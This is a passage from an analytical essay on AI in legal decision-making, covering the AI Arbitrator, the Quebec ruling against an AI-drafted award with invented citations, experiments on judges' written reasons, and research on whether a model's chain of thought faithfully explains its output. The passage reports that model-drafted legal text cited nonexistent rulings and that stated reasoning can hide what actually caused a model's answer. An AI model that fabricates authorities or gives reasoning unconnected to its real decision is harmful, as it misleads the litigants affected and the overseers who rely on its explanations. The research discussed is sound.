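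In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it with a binding decision, called an award. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, introduced a system it calls the AI Arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The Association developed the system using more than 1,500 past awards. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, and the system summarizes the case. The parties check the summary and can correct it. The system then assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues.

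The parties' check deals with part of the problem in *Tickner*. A builder whose main argument is missing from the summary can say so before the dispute is decided, whereas Dunn would first see the draft's version of her case in the refusal letter. Choosing documents-only disputes also avoids having to judge a witness from a transcript. But the parties can confirm only that the system has described their arguments correctly, not whether the human arbitrator then weighed those arguments or just edited the wording.

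In its own guidance, the Association encourages arbitrators to use AI tools but tells them not to delegate their reasoned judgment, according to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*. Arbitral bodies in London, Vienna, Stockholm and Silicon Valley have issued similar rules. An arbitrator who receives a complete draft award that already assesses the merits can meet that standard only by reconsidering questions that the draft presents as settled.

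### The award that a Quebec court set aside

A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because AI had drafted it, in breach of such a rule. This appears to be the first time a state court has done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, claimed that a Montreal health authority owed it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for beds that were available but empty and unpaid for 23 months. Their agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority confirmed its refusal to pay in November 2021, but the centre didn't give notice until August 2024. The arbitrator held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because it was too late.

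In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Osman and the association that represents such homes asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. The court could not consider whether the arbitrator had decided correctly, because in Quebec even a legally weak award stands unless it has one of a few listed defects. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. They won on their other argument, that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure.

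Their evidence came from the footnotes, where the arbitrator had cited three court rulings that do not exist, with reference numbers that belong to other cases. Nobody could find an article that the arbitrator quoted from a named legal scholar. The arbitrator also cited a nonexistent earlier award as upholding a 30-day limit in a contract. The closest match was a case about a 30-day limit in the Labour Code. The arbitrator had no other authorities for the award's own reasoning, since the remaining citations appeared only in summaries of each side's arguments.

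The health authority objected that no expert had testified that AI was involved. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, and found that the arbitrator had delegated the authority to decide and given up responsibility for checking the outcome.

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may consult colleagues and use clerks, research assistants and the notes that lawyers prepare for them, provided they remain responsible for the drafting. A court would not set aside every award with a false citation. The award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI very little, or on a less important point. In a full appeal, a court might uphold a correct decision despite the breach.

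The arbitrator may have reached the right result. On public policy, Sheehan relied on a genuine ruling in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a 120-day notice requirement against a building contractor. A careful arbitrator could have cited that ruling for much the same conclusion, but the award was still set aside. Sheehan quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who holds that it matters, at least partly, whether the deciding court itself has given an acceptable justification, and not whether somebody could. This is very close to Pasquale's view, and applying it here meant that a party lost an award it might have been entitled to.

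The finding of delegation is open to some doubt, because invented rulings prove only that nobody looked them up, not that a machine chose the outcome. The arbitrator may have decided at the hearing and then used a language model to write the award, delegating the reasons but not the decision. Sheehan would not have given this distinction much weight, because he thought that writing reasons is part of deciding well. He quoted a Court of Appeal ruling that people with a judicial function often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it.

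Courts in other countries may follow the ruling. Wolters Kluwer points out that the provision Sheehan applied closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce each other's awards. The provision depends on what the parties agreed, however, and builders who sign up for the AI Arbitrator have agreed to a machine-written draft, so they would struggle to object to one later. The question is still open in the United States. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI, but the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*.

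Without the invented citations, Osman would have had almost nothing to show the court. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there is no obvious error like this. If an arbitrator lets a model decide the case but checks the citations, the award looks like any other. The Quebec ruling therefore gives arbitrators a stronger reason to verify citations than to reason through the case themselves.

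Quebec's courts have since adopted common guidelines for their own judges. The guidelines allow generative AI to help with some supporting tasks but not to replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Violations of these rules are also hard to detect, because judges deliberate in private.

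### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Judges say an opinion "won't write" when, as Sheehan described, they cannot find honest reasons for the result they first had in mind. If this happens often, a person who hands over the writing loses a real safeguard. Otherwise, Pasquale's case has to rest on responsibility and respect alone.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the idea on serving judges in China. The judges read about a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them, hit the motorcycle and fatally injured one of them. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter and, if it was manslaughter, set a sentence. Half of them also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen cash was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with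 the bribe, so it should not have affected their decisions.

Some judges decided immediately, some had to write their reasons first, and others had to wait one minute before entering a decision. Liu found that the bribe affected the judges who wrote first significantly less, and that the forced pause reduced its effect about as much.

Early figures from this research cover 145 judges. Among those who decided immediately, the average sentence was 2.04 years if they knew about the bribe and 0.74 years if they did not. The averages were 0.96 and 0.62 years among those who wrote reasons first, and 0.98 and 0.65 years among those who paused first. Both procedures cut the gap from 1.3 years to about four months. But the groups were small, and in these early figures the reduction from writing was statistically significant only at the loose 10 per cent level, which the reduction from the pause just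 missed.

The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decision, averaging 64.4 per cent against 71.6 per cent for those who decided immediately. This is what one would expect if writing had made them question their first reaction.

A second case tested whether writing also makes judges ignore relevant facts. A poor worker, whose employer had not paid him for three months, stole cash from his colleagues. Half of the judges learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which under Chinese law calls for a longer sentence. Learning this added about a year to the sentence, whether the judges decided immediately, paused or wrote. So writing did not reduce the effect of a relevant fact, although it had reduced the effect of an irrelevant one in the first case.

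Liu's published article also reports a test in which someone other than the judge wrote the reasons, as law clerks do for some judges. This reinforced the judges' biases. For Pasquale, this is the most helpful result in the literature because it suggests that delegating the writing can do harm beyond losing the benefits of writing.

The result of the pause gives Pasquale's view less support. If waiting a minute helps as much as writing, the benefit probably comes from stopping to think, which an agency could arrange without requiring anyone to write. Writing still gives other people something to check, whereas a referee might not use the minute to think.

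Outside China, the effect looks less consistent. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, ran three survey experiments on Americans chosen to resemble the adult population. Some participants had to explain their views in a few sentences before choosing a policy. Others had to do a simple cost-benefit calculation, putting a dollar value on the benefit, multiplying it by the amount the policy would deliver and subtracting the cost, but they did not have to follow the result.

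In one experiment, participants were told that a highway bill came from either their own party or the opposing one. In another, they chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease, with the results described as either lives saved or deaths. People usually take more risks when they read about deaths, although the numbers are the same. In the third, a crop insurance scheme created either 500 jobs or 2,500, and a sensible person should prefer the scheme that creates more.

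| | Participants | Gap in choices without the procedure | Change with written reasons | Change with a cost-benefit calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's bill or the other party's | 4,679 | 29.7 points | Almost none | 10.9 points smaller |
| Deaths or lives saved | 1,975 | 28.3 points | 4.4 points smaller | 9.5 points smaller |
| 2,500 jobs or 500 | 1,171 | 0.2 points | 10.1 points larger | 5.3 points larger |

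A larger gap in the last row is an improvement, because it means people noticed the number of jobs. Written reasons had their clearest effect there, though even that effect was borderline. The 4.4 points in the second row could easily be due to chance.

The first row matters most for adjudication. Participants who favoured their own party's bill could explain their support in a few sentences and still favour it just as much. Chen and Libgober suggest that a calculation works better when a bias distorts how people evaluate evidence, because it makes them handle the evidence in a set way. Similarly, a referee who distrusts people who quit their jobs might easily write a paragraph against Dunn. Asking for the date of each event and the document that proves it might counter that distrust more than asking for reasons. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*,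 found in experiments in China that judges can also rationalise a biased decision with ordinary legal techniques.

These participants were ordinary citizens choosing policies. They wrote very little and had no reason to expect a court to read it. A referee who knows a higher tribunal may review the decision has more cause to be careful. But accountability can backfire when one option is easier to justify than the other. In Dunn's appeal, refusal is easier to justify because the resignation letter and the supervisor's denial are already in the file.

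Researchers in Sweden tried a more demanding exercise in a pilot with professional and lay judges. The judges assessed how far a witness's earlier conviction affected his credibility, and some first had to give reasons on both sides. Neither the professionals nor the lay judges showed much bias to begin with. The exercise helped the professionals slightly but did not help the lay judges.

Having to write reasons might affect people's willingness to depart from a legal rule, as well as their bias. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) describes four experiments that tested this in cases where the rule and fairness conflict. The experiments were pre-registered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plans in advance. Suppose the referee believes that Dunn never warned her employer, but also that the employer would have ignored her. A referee who need not explain the decision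 might quietly let her keep the benefit, while one who has to cite the statute might refuse. Lawyers would disagree about which decision is better, so a change in either direction would not by itself show that writing reasons improves decisions.

Overall, the evidence modestly supports the claim that people decide better if they write first. The best result comes from one set of small experiments, in which a short pause helped nearly as much as writing. Writing seems to do little to counter a firm prior loyalty, which is the kind of influence a losing party would most want removed.

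### From clerks to language models

Liu's finding about delegation may not apply to Nevada, because the order of events is different. A judge who leaves an opinion to a clerk normally decides the outcome first and then receives a well-written argument for it, which could plausibly strengthen any bias that went into the decision. In Nevada, the machine recommends an outcome before the referee has committed to one, so the referee may adopt the draft's mistakes. Liu's experiment did not address whether reviewers catch such mistakes.

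The argument applies much better to an evaluator who decides first and then asks a language model for the reasons. The danger may even be greater than with a clerk. A clerk who can't write a sound opinion supporting the judge's decision can go back and say so. A language model will usually produce a fluent argument for whichever side it is told to support, so the evaluator gets no warning that the decision is hard to justify. Users can reduce this problem by asking for the weakest point in the argument or for a draft on the other side, but people who are already sure of the answer seldom think to do so.

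A model may also have different biases from the person it works for. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had influenced the judges. The bribe in Liu's robbery case might not have influenced a drafter like this. Such a drafter would also provide little of the emotional engagement that Pasquale wants, though some defendants would prefer to be judged without it.

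Trials with working judges have tended to start with safer tasks. In one, described in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 judges used nine AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026 for work such as translation, legal research and revising text. They were not allowed to use the assistants for the final drafting of judgments and had to verify everything. Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 84 per cent thought AI was compatible with the judicial role under a clear framework. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the participants needed so much support. The project measured how much the judges used the tools and how well they liked them, so it cannot show whether the tools changed any decisions.

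A direct test of Nevada's arrangement would randomly assign appeals to three groups of referees. One group would see the AI draft first, another would record a provisional decision before opening the draft, and the third would work without a draft. Experienced referees with plenty of time would then decide the same appeals independently, so that researchers could compare the groups' error rates as well as their speed.

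An agency could adopt the middle option before the results are in. It could require Dunn's referee to write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it before opening the draft. This would take a few minutes and restore the order that worked in Liu's experiment. The agency could also compare these dated notes with the signed decisions to see how often the draft had changed the referee's mind.

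## The view that machines should not face a stricter test than people

A dated note would record what Dunn's referee believed was the main reason, and the referee could be mistaken. Nobody asks a referee to show how their brain weighed the resignation letter against the text message. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators ask for something very similar from machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

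One of their examples is a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if they were less accurate. Under such a rule, an agency might have to reject a drafting tool that made fewer mistakes than its referees and keep using the referees, even though engineers can't read the referees' brains either.

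### Reasons at the level people use

Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain behaviour. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night. A physicist could describe the matter in her brain, and a biologist could describe how its parts work together, but her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a home. This third kind of explanation mentions only beliefs and desires. A judge's reasons for a sentence are of the same kind, though they involve more beliefs, and adding technical detail would make them less useful to the people they are meant for.

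A machine should therefore have to explain its decisions at Mary's level and no deeper. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that her night driving raised her predicted risk of an accident, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done at most 10 per cent of her driving at night.

In 2018, the typical opaque system produced a score or a category, so getting readable reasons out of it was hard. A language model writes readable reasons easily, but the agency now has to find out whether they are true. The argument for equal treatment still applies, though it is now about how truthful we require a referee's reasons to be.

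Zerilli and colleagues would base the standard on the stakes of a decision, not on who or what makes it. Certifying a program in advance might be enough if it only ranks web pages. Parole decisions would also need regular performance reviews, whether a person or a machine makes them. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, however, they thought regulators could probably justify holding it to a stricter standard. They saw no similar case for demanding more transparency from AI because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

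Bridget McCormack now argues that machines should not face a stricter test than people. She is president of the American Arbitration Association, which offers the AI Arbitrator, so she has an interest in people trusting that product. The association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* sets out her view that people accept high-stakes decisions from judges and arbitrators whose reasoning they often can't see, whereas designers can build AI systems that show their reasoning.

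McCormack is right about people. *The Blank Sheet* (Engel, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of the German Constitutional Court's rulings come without written reasons. The claim about machines is partly right. An engineer can rerun a machine's decision on a construction dispute with one invoice removed, which nobody can do with an arbitrator who has already decided. But the reasoning set out in a machine's draft award may not accurately record what produced it. If machines can be more transparent than people, the exception that Zerilli and colleagues allow for accuracy would seem to apply to transparency too, and we should ask more of machines.

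### Uncertainty about the right rule

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the Fordham law professor Cox (2026) doubts that judges explain themselves fully even when they are unbiased and know exactly why they decided as they did. Cox's argument depends on normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain after all the facts are known.

Suppose that Dunn sent her message an hour before she resigned, and the statute doesn't say how much notice an employer needs. The referee thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that an hour was too short, but also that wrongly refusing Dunn would do three times as much harm as wrongly paying her. If a wrongful payment counts as 1, paying her has an expected harm of 0.55, and refusing has an expected harm of 0.45 × 3, or 1.35. The referee sensibly pays her. The decision letter will probably say that an hour's notice is enough, although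 the referee thinks it is more likely to be too short.

Critics of automated decisions often demand what Cox calls an aligned explanation, a justification that matches how the decision-maker actually reached the decision. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty will not generally provide one, so the demand gives us no reason to prefer such judges to machines.

This point about people is weaker than it first appears, because the referee in this example knows how they reached the decision and could add two sentences about it to the letter. The main obstacle is custom, which a rule requiring evaluators to state their uncertainty could change. Such a rule would help less when the person doesn't know what influenced them.

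Cox then uses the same uncertainty to criticize supporters of machines, who often say that people have a right to a better decision rather than a human one. These supporters assume that designers know what "better" means or, if not, can simply pick a rule and build it in. An agency that built in the more likely reading of the statute would refuse everyone who gave an hour's notice, however badly a wrong refusal would hurt them.

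Picking a rule can also violate the principle of dominance, which rules out choosing an option that is worse than another on one view and better on none. Suppose two results are equally good under the more likely reading of a statute, but the first is much better under the other reading. Anyone who takes both readings seriously should choose the first, but a machine that considers only the more likely reading might choose either.

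The objection is strongest against a scoring system with a fixed formula. The agency could instead instruct a language model to consider both readings and the consequences of a mistake under each. But someone would still have to decide how to compare those consequences, and the instruction would apply to every claimant.

### Judges whose reasons left out a cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the usual psychological source for the claim that people misreport their own reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such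 a choice, much as an onlooker would. These explanations can still be correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Judges have more training and more time than shoppers. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The defendant, a general, had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether his help counted as aiding the crimes only if he had specifically directed it at them.

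The experiment had a two-by-two design, in which the researchers varied two things independently and compared four groups. The first was an earlier ruling, a weak precedent that should have had some influence on the decision. The second was a set of legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant, so that some judges had a more sympathetic defendant than others. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

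The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. But the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other considerations of law and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

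If the groups were equal in size, the gap amounts to about seven judges out of sixteen. Because the experiment compares groups, it cannot show which judges the defendant's character swayed, or whether they hid the influence or were unaware of it. That distinction matters to rule-makers because the threat of a penalty might make judges disclose an influence, but only if they know about it.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a larger version with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. These judges also set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent, how sympathetic the defendant was, and an anchor, which is a number that can pull people's judgement towards it. Here the anchor was a short, medium or long sentence figure. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, with a smaller estimate than the defendant's attributes or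 the anchor, both of which were legally irrelevant. The judges' written reasons differed between countries, but not between common law systems, which rely heavily on precedent, and civil law systems, which rely more on codes.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), however, found no evidence in *Law Matters* that sympathy affected the decisions of 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann had fixed their plans in advance, which makes this result hard to dismiss. Perhaps a car accident arouses less feeling than a war crime. The evidence that the law had an effect was also weak at best. In all three experiments, therefore, the law judges write about seems to influence them less than their reasons suggest, but the evidence that sympathy influences them instead is less consistent.

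Judges may also leave a respectable influence out of their stated reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small number of official Guiding Cases. In a survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, 52 per cent said that earlier cases barely influenced them, and another 10 per cent said that earlier cases had no influence. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes appeal with one of three precedents. Of the judges whose precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those given the other two precedents.

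The computer recorded what the judges read. They spent 13 per cent of their time on the precedent and 4 per cent on statutes, and 68 per cent of them opened the precedent before the statute. Only 29 per cent mentioned the precedent in their reasons. This is good evidence that judges consult material they don't cite. The estimate of how much the precedent changed their decisions is less certain, because each group had only about sixteen judges and the seven-country experiment found little effect. The omission also differs from the one in the American experiment, because these judges worked under a rule about what they could cite. A statement of constraints could have disclosed that rule without accusing anyone of bias.

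Liu and Li's experiments examined how a judge can reach a biased result without writing anything improper. They found that Chinese judges influenced by an irrelevant factor could interpret a legal standard or concept strategically, adjust whether a law applied, infer or deny that one event caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and draw different conclusions from the same facts. A referee who disliked Dunn could do most of this in one page. They could write that "good cause" should be read narrowly, that she left for some reason other than childcare, or that the undated message was late, and an honest referee might write any of the same things.

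Dunn is therefore unlikely to detect the bias from her own letter. Writing the reasons first may reduce the bias, as Liu's earlier experiment with the bribe suggested, but any bias that remains does not show in the finished reasons.

### How courts treat unstated reasons

Courts have long known that officials have reasons they don't state, and mostly choose not to look for them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock market agencies challenged the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for their services. A trial court let them question the Secretary about how he had reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this questioning was improper because courts and administrators should respect each other's independence.

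Under this rule, Dunn's lawyer ordinarily couldn't make a federal official testify that they had read an AI draft before the transcript, or had spent only ten minutes on the file. Under an exception from the 1971 case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, courts may inquire into an official's thinking if the challenger first makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. This is hard to do without already having some of the evidence the inquiry is supposed to uncover.

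The challengers did have such evidence in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the US census, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that his own department had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to make the request.

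The Court voted five to four to send the decision back to the department. It found that neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act prevented the Secretary from asking the question, but it rejected his explanation for doing so. In the extract printed in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), the Court contrasts this with the typical case, in which an agency may have "both stated and unstated reasons". Here the sole stated reason seemed contrived. The dissenting justices objected that the ruling gave challengers a new way to attack official decisions purely as pretexts, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

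The legal standard for people is therefore lenient. American courts accept incomplete reasons, and they reject sham reasons if someone can prove they are a sham. The judges in the war crimes experiment would easily have met this standard, because they were no doubt thinking about the precedent as they wrote about it, even if it did not change the result.

If courts applied the same standard to Dunn's AI draft, the draft could omit some causes of the refusal, but the missing date would have to be a real ground for it. An engineer could test this by adding a date to the message and rerunning the file many times. If nearly every draft still refused the benefit for another invented reason, the agency should suspect that the original reason was a sham.

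*Morgan* gives no reason to forbid that test. The Court wanted to protect officials from interrogation by judges, and a program has no independence of that kind to protect. Holding people and machines to the same standard of truthfulness is consistent with inspecting machines much more closely, because inspecting a machine takes fewer resources and does less harm. Zerilli and colleagues argue effectively against demanding a perfect explanation from machines, but their argument is much weaker against examining them.

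### Language models in the judges' experiment

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to judges. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like a human judge, with little success. They call it a formalist, a judge who applies legal rules strictly without regard to sympathy or the wider consequences.

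If GPT-4o cited the precedent in its reasons, as legal writing normally does, it would have identified something that affected its decisions. The judges also cited the precedent, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. On this one point, GPT-4o's reasons would have been more accurate than the judges'. That supports the case against a double standard, though the experiment tested only two of the factors that might influence the model.

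It is doubtful that this also makes the model a better judge. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed the law and not their sympathies, as GPT-4o later did, but few people would let them decide appeals. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges. He also said that it isn't clear whether a model's stated reasons are what motivate its decisions.

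A follow-up called *Silicon Formalism* used Klerman and Spamann's car accident scenario, in which a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, according to passages that readers quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. The human judges sometimes departed from it. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure as an error, but concedes that some may not be mistakes, because a flexible legal standard lets judges reach a different result.

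Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this rigidity on a larger scale, comparing three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness if told to follow the law, and ignored the law if told to be fair. Having to give reasons affected people's answers but had little effect on the models'. Requiring an AI system to give written reasons may therefore give Dunn something to contest without improving the decision.

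However, irrelevant influences can affect models too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Defendants' courtroom statements changed how severe the verdicts were, and emotional appeals could backfire. The political ideologies Wu assigned to the jurors also had a strong effect, but this mainly shows that the models can play a role.

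*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which someone's prestige makes them seem better in other ways. But they were more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think someone morally better because another person has wronged them. So a model that is formalist in a war crimes appeal may not be formalist in other cases. A model that drafts Dunn's decision might not be swayed by her childcare problem but still be influenced by how she describes her employer's behaviour.

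### Differences that might justify a stricter test

One objection to this view is that people can be questioned and punished, and machines can't, at least not in the same way. A referee who lies to a superior, for example, may lose their job. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and a machine without such motives doesn't need them. The agency that uses the machine does have motives, but a court can penalise it. So the lack of a person to punish doesn't show that the machine's explanation must be deeper than a referee's.

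Little evidence supports the claim about questioning. Under *Morgan*, the losing party usually cannot question a federal official, and the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study gave sincere answers that left out the real cause. Questioning does help with things a person knows and would rather not mention. Dunn's referee, for example, could certainly say whether they had replayed the recording.

Defenders of human decisions also point to panels and appeals, where colleagues can challenge weak reasoning. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this works reliably. They cite a research review that found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though jurors decide in groups. They also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. They acknowledge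 that this setting differs from a high-level public committee.

A better argument for panels is that different people make different mistakes. If three referees are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent. Three copies of a model that all make the same mistakes will still be wrong in 10 per cent. Human errors are not fully independent, since a sympathetic defendant may sway a whole panel, so the real advantage is smaller.

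This reply has experimental support. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two invented cases, and finds that the models' sentences varied much less. Katz and Zamir also found that models varied far less than people. Consistency is welcome when the answer is right, because two people with the same case should get the same result, but it also means that asking a model again is unlikely to reveal a mistake.

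Using several different models might restore some independence, but the evidence conflicts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports much less disagreement between models than between people, even across model families and with different prompts. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports wide disagreement among five AI systems asked whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if they could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, Gemini Pro did so 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Models may agree on questions that have a conventional answer and differ on those that depend on values. An agency would have to test this on its own cases before treating a second model as an independent check.

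The remaining difference is the number of cases. One referee decides perhaps a few hundred appeals a year, while one model may draft every appeal in the state. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people also have enormous influence, such as national supreme court judges, whose rulings bind everyone. They add that if greater reach means higher stakes, the stricter standard should apply to anyone with that reach, human or machine.

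A model can decide thousands of cases. What this implies for the standard is a matter of argument, and Zerilli and colleagues' principle leads to stricter treatment than they seem to expect. A drafting tool that handles every appeal has the reach of the official who sets policy for the whole agency, so the agency should have to examine the tool's results across all those appeals, as it would for a new policy. The comparison with a supreme court is also imperfect, because lawyers can read a court's binding rule and argue about it. If the drafting tool treats every undated message as worthless, it has in effect introduced a rule of evidence for the whole state, possibly without Dunn or the agency knowing.

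## The view that a model's stated reasoning does not explain its output

Suppose an agency suspects that its drafting tool ignores undated messages. The model writes a page of reasoning before each draft, and the agency stores these pages and can read them. On Dunn's page, the model wrote that her message has no date and so cannot prove when she raised the childcare problem. Barez and colleagues would say that the agency cannot conclude from this that the missing date led to the refusal. The page might describe how the model reached its output, but somebody has to test whether it does before anyone relies on it.

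People who hold this view object to researchers treating reasoning text as an explanation of the model's behaviour, because experiments have repeatedly found cases where it leaves out or misdescribes what produced the answer. They don't object to using the text, which often improves a model's answers and gives an expert something to check.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions:

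- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. An engineer can change "the resignation letter does not mention childcare" to its opposite in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the draft still refuses the benefit, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the reasoning and not from something else. Take the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and add a false line to the prompt saying that the three sides add up to 32. A model may write out the usual steps and then copy 32 as its answer. The text looks like a calculation, but the false line supplied the result.
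- Completeness: the text discloses every factor that was critical to the result. If swapping two of Dunn's exhibits reverses the draft, the order of the exhibits belongs in the account.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law. "Her letter does not mention childcare, so she never told anyone about it" fails this condition.

Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions because it tests whether the reasoning justifies the refusal. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement seems right. If the model did infer from the letter that Dunn told nobody, a text that reports this inference is faithful, and it is useful to the agency because it exposes the mistake.

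It is hard to test whether a reason affected a decision when there were two reasons and either was sufficient. Suppose Dunn lacked good cause and also filed her appeal too late. An engineer who deletes either reason from the reasoning will still get a refusal, so each looks irrelevant, although together they fully explain the result. Barez and colleagues point out that language models often have several internal routes to an answer, and when a researcher blocks one, another can produce the same answer. Tests that alter one step at a time may therefore make the reasoning look less important than it is.

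### How many researchers rely on the text

To find out how common the mistake is, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. GPT-4o read excerpts from the papers and sorted them into five levels by how much they relied on the reasoning text to show what a model was doing.

In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a central claim would fail if the model's stated reasoning were unfaithful. Most of these papers used the reasoning as part of their method, for example to diagnose a model's errors. A smaller group, 3.1 per cent of all the papers, relied on it for safety, for example to detect deception or to argue that a system was safe to deploy. A further 15.2 per cent presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not rest their main results on it.

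The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, at 14 of 37. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers to say much about either field. Barez and colleagues also describe legal systems in which a model works through a syllogism (the rule, the facts, the conclusion) before it predicts a judgment. The designers of these systems call the result more explainable. A syllogism is a good form for a justification, but using one doesn't make the text more likely to have caused the prediction.

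The 21.7 per cent figure is an estimate because it relies on GPT-4o's reading of excerpts. It describes what researchers were writing by mid-2025, and the habit may have changed since.

### Rearranging the options

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published the experiment that started much of this work. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In the ordinary version, the position of the correct answer varied across the examples. In the biased version, the researchers reordered the examples' options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. They then compared each model's answers to a new question under the two versions.

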